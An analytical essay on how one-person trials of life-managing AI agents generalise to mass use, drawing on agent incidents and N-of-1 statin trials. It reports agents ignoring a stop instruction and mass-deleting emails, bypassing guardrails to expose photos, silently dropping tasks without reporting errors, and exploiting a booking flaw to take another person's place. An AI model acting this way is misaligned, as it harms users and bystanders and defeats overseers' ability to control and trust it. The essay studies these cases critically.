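# What Single-User Trials of Life-Managing AI Can and Cannot Reveal About Population-Wide Alignment

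## What a one-person trial measures and what mass use adds

Life-managing AI makes or carries out everyday personal decisions for someone, such as those about spending, scheduling, health habits and messages. Google's assistant Gemini gained a mode for this in 2026, now called Tasks. Josh Woodward, the vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, tried it on a family errand. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that he asked for an early Friday service appointment for a 2019 Honda Odyssey at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini found both on Google Maps, called them at the same time, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar, all in under five minutes.

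An account like this is the loosest form of a single-user trial, a test in which one consenting person uses the system and observers look for the results in that person's life. The strictest form is the N-of-1 trial, a randomised experiment in which one person switches repeatedly between treatment and comparison. A pilot is a test on a small group of consenting people before wide release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced one in October, a research preview of a personal agent for professionals and small business owners with too much to keep track of. The preview was open by waitlist to paying subscribers in the United States.

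An AI agent can go from trial to mass use within months. Google released Gemini Tasks to selected testers in May 2026 under the name Gemini Spark, then to American subscribers of one paid tier, and in November to hundreds of millions of people free of charge, according to Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026). By 3 December Google had added 184 markets to the first six, as Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*. People can generalise from one user's experience to everyone's even sooner. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, about Meta's personal agent, concludes in its headline that such agents will probably change the world.

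Population-wide alignment has no standard definition. Here it means that a system in mass use serves its users' considered interests, respects non-users and leaves people collectively no worse off. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. In the errand, the system served Woodward if Friday morning was what Woodward wanted and would still have wanted after thinking about the price. Respect for non-users concerns how it treated whoever answered the phone at the dealership. The collective result is what happens to service bookings once most callers are agents.

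*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) drew a similar, earlier distinction between direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of harm to others, and social alignment, which also considers the welfare of everyone the system affects. Its example of a social alignment failure is a recommendation model that raises engagement on a social network, as assigned, but sharply increases political polarisation. The three-part definition is more useful for judging trials for two reasons. First, it refers to users, since "operator" is ambiguous for a consumer agent when Google builds and runs Gemini but Woodward gives it errands. Second, it separates effects on non-users from the collective result, which social alignment combines. An observer of a single-user trial can hear how the agent speaks to a receptionist, but cannot observe the collective result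 of mass use.

### The comparison in symbols

Let Y_i(z, p) be how well person i fares, on whatever scale one has chosen. The value of z is 1 if person i has the agent and 0 if not, and p is the share of other people who have it. A one-person trial estimates

Y_i(1,0) − Y_i(0,0),

which is what the agent does for person i while nobody else has one. (It can only estimate this, because nobody can watch the same person live the same week both with the agent and without it.) Mass use produces something else, the average over everyone of

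Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,0).

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) defines the same two contrasts for people who quit social media, calling them the local-intervention and global-intervention effects. Felton compares this to quitting smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one tenant quits, the neighbours' smoke still harms that tenant, so a study of lone quitters would understate the benefit of everyone in the building quitting.

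Getting from one quantity to the other requires four terms. An average effect is the mean difference the system makes across a group of people, which must be stated because the effect varies by group. Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to take part, so that participants differ from everyone else. Volunteer bias is the error of treating results from people who chose to take part as results for everyone. Interference occurs when one person's outcome depends on whether other people use the system. The classic example is infectious disease, where *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that the usual assumption of no interference generally fails because one person's infection depends on who else has been vaccinated.

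Now take any one person and add and subtract Y_i(1,0), the outcome of having the agent alone:

Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,0) = [Y_i(1,0) − Y_i(0,0)] + [Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(1,0)].

Average both sides over everyone. The left side becomes the mass effect. The first bracket becomes everyone's average effect when each has the agent alone, and the other bracket becomes the average change that users undergo when all the rest join them. A trial, however, reports the average for its volunteers. Subtract that from both sides and the result is

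mass effect − volunteers' average effect = selection term + interference term,

where the selection term is everyone's average effect minus the volunteers', and the interference term is the average over everyone of Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(1,0).

Suppose that volunteers gain 4 points from the agent, that the average person would gain 1, and that universal use lowers each user's outcome by 2. The selection term is 1 − 4 = −3 and the interference term is −2, so the mass effect is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The product leaves the population slightly worse off, even though the trial correctly measured a marked benefit to its volunteers. Testing ten thousand such volunteers, scattered so thinly that p stays near zero, would only estimate the 4 more precisely. A representative sample would remove the selection term and give an estimate of 1, which is still positive when the mass effect is negative.

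The everyone-versus-nobody comparison reduces to the ordinary average effect only when there is no interference, as *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) sets out. Even then, the average must be taken over the relevant population.

One can also split the mass effect along another route, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives for vaccines alongside the route taken above. Start with a person who has no agent and let everyone else get one; then give that person an agent too:

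Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,0) = [Y_i(0,1) − Y_i(0,0)] + [Y_i(1,1) − Y_i(0,1)].

Suppose the only person without an agent loses 4 points once everybody else has one. With a mass effect of −1, getting an agent in that world is worth 3 points. Each person is therefore right to keep the agent, even though the average person is a point worse off than before any agents existed. Retention could still be high and reviews good, because both reflect whether people want the agent given that others have it. Neither shows whether people are better off than they would be if nobody had one.

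The notation simplifies reality in at least three ways. First, p records how many other people have the agent but not which people, though a user's close colleagues presumably matter more than strangers do. Second, it treats "having the agent" as one fixed thing, but Google changed the underlying models between the May test and the November public release. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists rapidly changing systems among the threats to generalising from AI trials, along with convenience samples, short artificial tasks and participants who already know AI well. Third, p is no longer zero. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are already popular, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, so a trial begun today measures what an agent adds when a fair number of other people already have one.

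### Where interference would come from

A car dealership has a limited number of service appointments on Friday mornings. One owner with an AI agent can book an early one in five minutes. If every owner in town had an agent, the number of appointments would be the same and the phone lines would be busier. Human secretaries would create the same competition, but AI agents add to it because copies of one model tend to make similar decisions.

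In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence about their environment and each responded in a way that was useful on its own, yet the group left capacity idle. The group completed more jobs when each agent was given a different number and fewer when all were given the same one, although the overall rate of choosing each option was nearly the same, so the improvement came from making the agents differ. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar pattern with traffic, where a shared congestion warning shifted the agents' choices in the same harmful direction. Groups that mixed agents with people did better overall than groups of agents only, but the agents in the mixed groups did worse than the people. At one high share of agents, people's journeys averaged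 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

Both are laboratory games, so they demonstrate a mechanism but give little evidence of its size in a real town. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes more generally that alignment has to be established afresh at each level of organisation, but concedes that none of the studies it relies on shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. This gap matters less for trials than for the theory, because an agent that satisfies its test user, perfectly aligned or not, can still belong to a population that wastes what its members are competing for.

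Interference can also help people. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who had used an AI delegate earned an average surplus of 0.201, while the unassisted players facing them earned 0.218. *Choose Your Agent* interprets this as a benefit that adopters provide to their counterparts. If life-managing AI had a similar effect, a trial that measured only its participant would understate the benefit, and the interference term might well be positive.

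Mass use may also change how businesses treat AI agents. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on outside agents. A business has far more reason to write rules for software used by a million customers than for software used by one. An early user's experience may therefore depend on businesses not having responded yet.

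### Length and rare harms

Trials are usually short, which limits what they can show even about a single user. The social media trials that Felton discusses typically last one to three weeks, but they are meant to test a worry about years of use. Felton points out that a longer trial might find a larger effect, as benefits build up, or a smaller one, as people get used to them. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, warns that strong pilot results may be partly due to novelty, which can wear off at scale. If an agent finds a discount code and explains an electricity bill in its first week, that is surely a poor guide to what using it will be like in the fortieth week.

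Other effects need both time and scale to appear. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models a person's payoff from delegating heavily to AI as the quality of the outcome divided by the effort spent, plus a bonus that grows with the number of adopters. In the model, quality may rise at first, but past a threshold of adoption it falls because errors multiply while people lose the capacity to check them. Each person still has reason to delegate even then. The model is theoretical and has no measured threshold, but if it is even roughly right, early users will report the initial rise in quality.

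Suppose an agent does serious harm to one user in a thousand each year, independently of the others. A pilot that follows 100 people for a year has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no cases. It would need roughly 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At a hundred million users, the same rate means about 100,000 people harmed every year. The harm is part of the agent's true average effect even at the pilot's scale, but a pilot of 100 people will probably miss it.

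### Whose consent

Woodward agreed to let Gemini telephone dealerships that had not agreed to this beforehand. Gemini disclosed at once that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out. People whose messages sit in a user's inbox are in a weaker position. Anthropic notes that an agent that reads email and sends messages is "constantly deciding where information should go", and it built a separate classifier to guard against leaking sensitive information. The classifier is a sensible precaution, but a user who accepts the remaining risk does so partly on behalf of correspondents who may not know the agent exists.

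Consent works as a safeguard because the person who signs is the person who bears the risk. Interference breaks that link by affecting people who never signed. If a driver phones a dealership and finds Friday full because other people's agents booked the slots, nobody could have asked for that driver's consent, because nobody could have known in advance who would be affected. Requiring consent also makes an ethical trial's sample self-selected, since it excludes people who would have refused.

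### The best case for small trials

All of this assumes that alignment includes the collective result, which one can deny. Korinek and Balwit's definition of direct alignment disregards harm to other parties. If alignment means serving each person's own aims, trials on individuals are the most direct evidence there is. Korinek and Balwit say direct alignment can fail at three steps: working out what the person wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it correctly. A person who lives with an agent for a month can notice a failure at each step, whereas an aggregate figure on bookings completed or money saved cannot show that somebody never wanted the appointment.

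The defence is also practical, because someone deciding whether to take up an agent this month, while few others have one, needs to know their own Y_i(1,0) − Y_i(0,0), not a mass effect of −1. Felton, whose paper largely criticises reading too much into individually randomised trials, grants that they can inform a person's own decision to quit social media or a parent's decision about a child.

The case is strong on whether an agent pursues its user's aims. It is weaker on whether the user achieves them, because Y_i(1,1) is also an outcome for person i, and p appears in it. An agent may be entirely faithful to an owner who wants an early Friday appointment and still fail to get one because every other owner's agent was just as faithful and called first.

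## People who handed decisions to an AI agent, 2024 to 2026

Selection concerns people who did not volunteer, and interference concerns other people who also have the agent. A single-user trial can also mislead about its own user, because an agent that behaves well this month may not do so next month. This happened to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher and one of several people who have published accounts of giving AI charge of part of their lives.

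### A reporter's week of advice

Kashmir Hill, a reporter at The New York Times, ran an earlier trial in which AI tools mostly advised and she did the work. For one week in 2024 she used two dozen generative AI tools for nearly 100 decisions, including what her family ate, what she wore, how she had her hair cut and what colour she painted her office. ChatGPT wrote the grocery list and she went to the shop. It also picked a paint from a photograph of stripes she had put on the wall, but it called the colour "Secluded Woods", a name it had made up for Brisk Olive. AI came closest to acting in her place when it wrote messages to her relatives.

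Hill had no comparison week and judged the results herself. Her verdict was mildly favourable. The tools decided faster than she would have and made no terrible mistakes, and she found it a relief not to be choosing all the time, but they did not wow her and she was happy to take back control. Judith Donath, who studies people's relationship with technology at Harvard, told her that using AI was probably not much better than flipping a coin. Hill could not test this because she did not spend a week deciding by coin flip. She had put off repainting the office for more than a year because she could not choose a colour, and rolling a die with a colour on each face would have ended the delay too. A week of coin flips would have served as an active control, a comparison condition that resembles the treatment but lacks the ingredient being tested (here, the AI's judgement).

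Hill's main complaint was that the advice pushed her towards the ordinary. The chatbots' top suggestion for her office was taupe, and a colleague called an outfit approved by a styling app "mannequin core". Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, told Hill that language models tend to give the average of what everyone wants. That is plausible, but Hill had told the chatbots little more than that she was a journalist conducting an experiment and had a family, so they had little to go on except the average. The agents of 2026 can read their users' mail and might do better. If they do not, one taupe office still harms nobody, but if millions of people took the same few suggestions, they would end up living more alike, and no single household could notice the change.

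### Summer Yue's two inboxes

By early 2026 people could let an agent act directly on their accounts. One such agent, OpenClaw, is open source and runs on the user's own machine. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, describes it as a single program that runs continuously and connects the user's messaging apps and tools to an outside language model. The user gives it orders by text message, and every 30 minutes, by default, it also reads a checklist and decides whether anything requires action.

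Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence safety lab. For weeks she ran OpenClaw on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete. She then gave it access to her real inbox and instructed it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted her account with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

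Yue's explanation is context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long session that text includes the user's instructions, the emails the agent has opened and the record of its own actions. When the text reaches the limit, the agent replaces it with a shorter version, and anything left out no longer affects what the agent does. Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

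As a rough illustration, suppose the model can hold 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) and an average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 50 emails needs 25,000 tokens, an eighth of the space, so the agent never has to compact anything. A real inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million tokens, so an agent that reads all of it will compact its record about a dozen times, and may lose the instruction each time.

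If this is right, Yue could have kept testing with the toy inbox for years without learning of the danger, because the failure could not occur under the test conditions. This differs from a harm that strikes one user in a thousand, which a larger or longer pilot would eventually reveal.

Nor do the selection and interference terms account for the mistake. The person was the same in both stages, and nothing suggests that other people's use of OpenClaw had any bearing on the result. What changed was the job. To capture this, the notation needs a further entry for the circumstances of use. Yue's weeks of testing were informative about

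Y_i(1, p; toy inbox),

and she relied on them for

Y_i(1, p; real inbox).

A trial has the same weakness whenever its volunteers bring smaller or tidier tasks than later users will, and adding more volunteers with similar tasks does not fix it.

The trial also did some harm. Yue wrote that she became overconfident because the arrangement had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. Without that success, she might have kept the agent away from her real mail, or at least sat next to the machine. After the deletions, the agent apologised and told her that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval first. It had just ignored an instruction to wait, so this statement was weak evidence that it would follow the new rule, though a user could easily find it reassuring.

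### Eli Tan and Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Katie Paul of Reuters reported that Meta had modelled it on OpenClaw and added protections. A separate agent monitors Muse's planned actions and in certain cases prompts it to get the user's authorisation. This is relevant to Yue's accident because a check outside the main agent should not disappear when that agent compacts its record.

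Eli Tan of The New York Times tried Muse soon after its release. The Week's *Muse* (2026), which summarises Tan's review, gives no length for the trial, but it appeared only 27 days after Muse came out. Tan gave Muse access to bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs and Sheets, Ticketmaster and OpenTable. Muse carried out dozens of everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries and setting fantasy football line-ups, and did not buy anything without checking first. It also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and then passed the call to Tan. The outcome measure was Tan's overall opinion of Muse compared with whatever other apps Tan had used: "the most useful AI app I have ever used".

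Tan's experience shows that a consumer product could get through an insurer's phone queue in September 2026, which could not have been said of Hill's tools. It is less certain that software did all the work. Two weeks after the launch, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) described internal Meta posts according to which contractors had quietly placed some of the calls that users made through Muse. Nothing indicates that a contractor made Tan's call, but a user who hears only that the call went well cannot tell who made it. This matters for generalising from the call because Meta can supply human callers to early customers far more easily than to hundreds of millions of people, so the service a reviewer tested may not be the one everybody gets.

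What the agent can do also depends on how much access a person grants. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that each person decides how much access the agent gets. Tan acknowledged that opening up bank accounts and email might be too much for some people, but said it was the way to get the most out of Muse. A cautious user who connects only a calendar should therefore not expect Tan's results. Reece Rogers of Wired, whose review The Week also summarises, called Muse's browsing abilities impressive but came to feel that every interaction was a pretext for uploading more personal data to Meta. The two reviewers largely agree about what Muse can do but disagree about whether that justifies giving Meta so much personal data, and further demonstrations would not settle that disagreement.

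Other reviewers got closer to a measurement. Meta's chief AI officer had said that Muse can save a person $1,000, but a reporter who tried it saved $35, according to TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000*. This result does not disprove the claim, because "can save" is true if anyone saves that much. It would count heavily against a claim that people typically save $1,000, but measuring Muse's effect would also require knowing what the same reporter would have saved by going through the bills without it.

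In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Stephen Radochia (2026) compared the two agents directly and decided to stay with Muse for the time being. Such a test helps someone who has already decided to have an agent and is choosing between brands. It cannot show whether either agent improves life, because it included no period without one. Radochia had also published a favourable account of a week with Muse five weeks earlier, and so was probably more familiar with Muse than with Dots.

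### Who could use the agents at launch

The terms of release determined who could produce accounts like these. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that Muse was at first open to people aged 18 and over in the United States. The free version allowed up to 100 million tokens a week, and heavier users could pay $20 or $100 a month. Reviewers had OpenAI's Dots by mid-November. Claude Duet had the most restricted access, with a waitlist for paying subscribers.

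Each condition removes a group of people from the evidence. Muse's age limit excludes teenagers, and its restriction to the United States excludes people whose banks, insurers and clinics work differently. Duet's waitlist selects for people with enthusiasm as well as money. Although Muse was free and broadly available, the people who wrote about it early were hardly typical. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026), Radochia describes being slow to warm to AI, and is therefore a more useful witness than an enthusiast, but adds that a new agent from Meta would have been of no interest a year earlier. The trial took place after that change of mind, and someone who was still uninterested would not have written the article.

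PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) notes that Muse topped the App Store rankings within 10 days of its launch, and that the harder questions are whether people trust it and whether anyone pays for it. A download ranking doesn't show either, because it reflects only people's decisions to try the app.

### What Meta's employees found

Meta's staff tried Muse before its public release. Vishal Shah, the vice-president for AI products, told Reuters that the company had held back a planned release in April to make the agent more secure, and that the extra work had brought it up to the "minimum bar" for release. Employees were still reporting mixed results in the week of the launch, according to internal posts that Paul describes. One had found Muse so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Another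 had asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that he had to log in again several times within a few minutes.

In the most instructive report, an employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without mentioning them and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. A user who heard nothing would conclude that no tickets had come up, so a review based on that user's impressions would count this failure as a success or leave it out. The employee presumably caught it by checking what the agent was doing, but people delegate this kind of task so that they don't have to keep checking.

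Employees are an unusual sample because they have more technical knowledge than the public and may be reluctant to criticize a colleague's product. Still, they found faults that are absent from The Week's summary of Tan's review. The two accounts can both be accurate, since an agent can be good at one task and bad at another. Ordering groceries is a short task with an obvious result, while watching for tickets takes hours of unattended work with no visible activity. An overall opinion of an agent therefore depends heavily on which tasks the reviewer chose.

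Paul reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40 per cent in a year, and that the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70 per cent, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents. These figures describe the company's own systems, and the report gives no failure rate for Muse. The posts about Muse are individual complaints and compliments, with no count of the employees testing it or the tasks they tried. Most accounts published since the launch are similar. The News International's *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (2026), for instance, covers one writer who handed over email, credit cards, health data and children's logistics.

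### People who never agreed to take part

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began tinkering with OpenClaw in January 2026. He had it send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Unlike Boyd, those contacts had not chosen to run the software, which he later called half-baked.

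The people who received Hill's messages were in the same position, though the agent's messages were few and kind. Her husband knew at once that she had not written the affectionate text telling him it was fine to go golfing. Her mother, who got a loving message from a video avatar, thought Hill was angry with her. Her mother-in-law, invited over, said, "I felt so loved, and then it struck me that it might be AI." Hill deserves credit for asking them. A single-user trial can record effects on non-users if the tester asks about them, but few testers do.

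The mother-in-law's doubt also points to a harm that grows with adoption. While AI-written messages are rare, most people who receive a warm note have no reason to wonder who wrote it. Once such messages are common, recipients can also doubt notes that people wrote themselves, including people who have never used an agent. Other people's use of agents would then harm them, and that harm would not appear in any user's review. Nobody knows how large it would be, and people may well get used to the doubt.

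In an August 2026 incident, an AI agent helped its user by harming someone else. Willison (2026) quotes a message from an OpenClaw agent that was working on an Australian gym's booking website. The agent had discovered that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waitlist, then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third. Measured by the user's outcome, this is a small gain, but the person who had been first lost their place and may have blamed a fault in the website.

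A single-user trial would count the harm in this case as a benefit, because the gym agent moved its user up the waitlist by taking another person's place. Agents also compete for scarce bookings when they all follow the rules, but that is a separate problem. To catch this harm, a tester would have to read through the agent's actions, since the result alone looks like good service. The site's owner might never notice a few agents doing this, but if many found the same gap, a place on the waitlist would soon be worthless to everyone, including the agents' own users.

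Sometimes the user's own consent falls short. People who let Muse make calls agreed to share details with an AI system, but Stanciuc reports that contractors were behind some of those calls and that Meta employees raised privacy concerns about this. People would not want to read out a member number or the answer to a security question to a stranger. UNU gives another example, of a man whose OpenClaw agent had begun screening his dating matches on its own initiative. He had at least installed the agent, but if it turned people down before he saw their messages, they had no way of knowing that.

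### Possibility, rate and cause

One good account is enough to establish that something can happen. In February 2026, Yue's screenshot showed that an agent clearly instructed to wait for approval can fail to wait, and a thousand satisfied users would not change that. Tan's call to the insurer showed that a consumer agent can make such calls. Accounts like these also appeared within days or weeks, before any formal study could have finished, and gave developers specific faults to repair.

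They need checking even for this purpose, because details change as a story spreads. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says Boyd's agent sent the 500 messages to random contacts, whereas The Star says they went to Boyd and his wife as well as random contacts. That is a large discrepancy for anyone interested in harm to non-users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes Yue's case more carefully, as something she reported, but it lists OpenClaw users and email account holders in general among those allegedly harmed, based on a single news report.

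The accounts don't establish how many people used an agent or how many had problems, so they can't give a failure rate. One mass deletion would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if 1,000 people had connected OpenClaw to their main inbox by February, but 1 in 100,000 if 100,000 had. Others may also have lost mail and told no one. Yue's story spread because of her job, and an accountant with the same experience would probably have got less attention. Favourable accounts are selected in a similar way, since editors prefer an agent that transforms or wrecks a life to one that saves a few minutes. Counting the published stories on each side therefore doesn't show how often agents help or harm their users.

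The cause is uncertain even in Yue's well-documented case. Her theory that compaction was responsible fits the facts, but her real inbox differed from the toy one in its contents as well as its size. When somebody suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not figured this part out. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* told her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. None of her three messages consisted of that word alone, which might explain why they failed, but not why the deletions began.

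A tester could check Yue's explanation by running the agent 50 times on copies of a large inbox and counting how often it waits. In half of the runs, the tester would give the instruction to wait in conversation, and in the other half, the tester would store it in a file that the agent rereads. If the agent waited far more often with the stored file, Yue's explanation would gain a good deal of support. The experiment would not show whether Yue would be better off with an agent sorting her mail. That depends on how her own weeks with an agent compare with her weeks without one, and those weeks, unlike an inbox, cannot be copied.

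## The statin trials: how to run a sound experiment on one person

An N-of-1 trial can compare one person's average over many weeks with an agent to their average over many weeks without one, since nobody can live the same week both ways. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, trace doctors' use of the method to a 1953 proposal by Hogben and Sim, which had little effect until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University began promoting the idea some thirty years later. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials. Two widely publicised series concern statins, and they are especially useful here because the patients had already experimented on themselves and had mostly drawn the wrong conclusion.

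### Sixty people who had given up statins

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce major vascular events by more than 20 per cent. Most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects. But in placebo-controlled trials with over 80,000 participants, people on statins had no more symptoms than people on placebo. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, point out that this gives little comfort to a patient in pain, who may hear it as an accusation of lying. The average result also does not show whether the statin harms this particular patient.

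Researchers at Imperial College London designed the SAMSON trial to test, for each patient separately, whether statins were causing their symptoms. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms and did not intend to restart. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four held a statin (atorvastatin, 20 mg a day), four held placebo tablets that looked the same, and four were empty. A statistician randomized the order, and neither the participants nor the other staff knew which tablets were which. Every day the participants scored their symptoms in a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. Anyone who found a month's tablets intolerable could stop early and start the next bottle the following month. Forty-nine people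 completed the year.

The mean score was 8.0 in months with no tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Both kinds of tablet clearly made people feel worse than no tablet, but the gap of 0.9 between them was well within what chance would produce. Doctors call harm that comes from expecting harm the nocebo effect. The researchers measured it by the share of the statin's symptoms that placebo also produced:

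nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets) = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 ≈ 0.89.

Howard and colleagues report 0.90, presumably from unrounded scores. About nine tenths of these people's symptoms on statins came from taking a tablet, and at most a small part came from the statin itself.

The empty bottles make this calculation possible. Without them the trial would have yielded only the scores of 15.4 and 16.3, which would fit equally well with people who ache whatever they take. The other statin series, StatinWISE, had no periods without tablets. It gave 200 people three two-month periods on the same statin and three on placebo, and *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean difference of −0.11 on a ten-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.36 to 0.14. This is strong evidence that the statin added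 little or nothing to muscle symptoms on average, but it cannot separate a nocebo effect from ordinary aches.

The SAMSON participants had been right that they felt worse on statins, but they had misidentified the cause. Because of their symptoms, 26 of the 60 gave up at least one statin month early, and 23 gave up at least one placebo month early. Paying closer attention would not have helped, because the obvious test, stopping the tablets, often brought relief whether or not they contained a statin. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50 per cent of the occasions when people stopped the statin and on 60 per cent of those when they stopped the placebo.

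Informal testing also misleads because people choose when to stop and restart. They stop a tablet when they feel worst, when they would probably improve anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. They restart when they feel well and are likely to get worse. This timing makes the tablet look worse than it is, but it would make an AI agent look better. Somebody who starts using an agent in the most chaotic week of the year will probably have a calmer week next and attribute the improvement to the agent. Fixing the schedule in advance removes this error because the user then starts the agent in good weeks and bad ones alike.

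Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were back on statins. Ten of those 30 had stopped taking tablets early during the trial because of intolerable symptoms.

### The ratio that failed

The researchers originally planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant, because the patients who advised them found a personal percentage easy to understand. The researchers assumed each ratio would fall between 0 and 100 per cent. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a 95 per cent interval from −62.3 to 66.7.

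The ratio is unstable when its denominator, the difference between the statin and no-tablet scores, is close to zero. Suppose one participant scores 8.0 with no tablets, 12.0 on placebo and 8.1 on the statin. The ratio is 4.0 / 0.1 = 40. If the statin score had been 7.9 instead, the ratio would have been −40. A few such participants can dominate the average. SAMSON had several, because some participants had no more symptoms on the statin than without it, and a few had fewer. Because the statin did them no harm, the share of its harm that placebo reproduces has no meaning for them.

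On the advice of an independent statistician, the researchers pooled the participants' scores and then calculated a single ratio, which gave the 0.90. Changing a trial's main outcome after seeing data is normally a reason for suspicion, but it matters less here because Howard and colleagues also published the failed figure, and the three mean scores support the finding without any ratio.

The individual records were still useful. Participant 53 had essentially no side effects all year, despite having given up statins before. Participant 10 had intense symptoms in every kind of month. Participant 45 got worse on both kinds of tablet. These are three different problems, and each person could see their own on a chart. But four months of each kind is little data for someone whose symptoms fluctuate. Daily scoring only partly helps, because a bad Tuesday tends to follow a bad Monday, so thirty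 scores from one month contain much less information than thirty independent ones. Ignoring this autocorrelation can make a run of good days look like an effect of treatment, and De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which about 84 per cent of medical N-of-1 publications ignored it.

### How pooling works

There is a compromise between trusting each person's noisy result and replacing it with the group's average. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, set it out as a hierarchical model, which has one level for individuals and another for the group. At the lower level, person i's own trial gives an estimate d_i of the treatment's effect, with standard error s_i. At the upper level, the model treats people's true effects as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. In the simplest version, with μ and τ known, the best estimate for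 person i is

w_i d_i + (1 − w_i) μ, where w_i = τ² / (τ² + s_i²).

The weight w_i is close to 1 when the person's own data are precise or people differ a lot, and close to 0 when the data are noisy or people are similar.

Suppose that an agent improves people's days by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between people, and that one user's own trial shows a gain of 10 with a standard error of 4. The user's own result gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so the estimate for this user is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2, or about 4.9, which is more than halfway from the user's result to the group's mean. If a longer trial had reduced the standard error to 1, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate 9.2. Other people's results should affect the estimate for this user because a gain of 10 is rare in such a group, and some of it is probably luck.

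A pooled average can also hide differences between people who finish a trial and those who leave early. Schmid and Yang reanalyse a set of trials in which 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease alternated between two special diets. Pain on the stricter diet was on average 3.0 points lower than on the children's usual diet, about the smallest change that counts as clinically important. Yet 12 of the 21 children who completed every period clearly benefited, compared with 4 of the 24 who withdrew early. Excluding those who withdrew would have made the diet look better than it was. Excluding people who switched off an AI agent in the third week of a trial would likewise make the agent look better than it was.

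The usual diet always came first, so a child whose pain was already easing, or whose family had new hope, would have shown a gain on either special diet. Only the order of the two special diets was random, and Schmid and Yang found no difference between them. Both diets may have worked, but they looked favourable only in comparison with the usual diet, whose place in the order was not random. Most reviews of AI agents make the same kind of comparison, between life before the agent and life after.

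### Whose average it is

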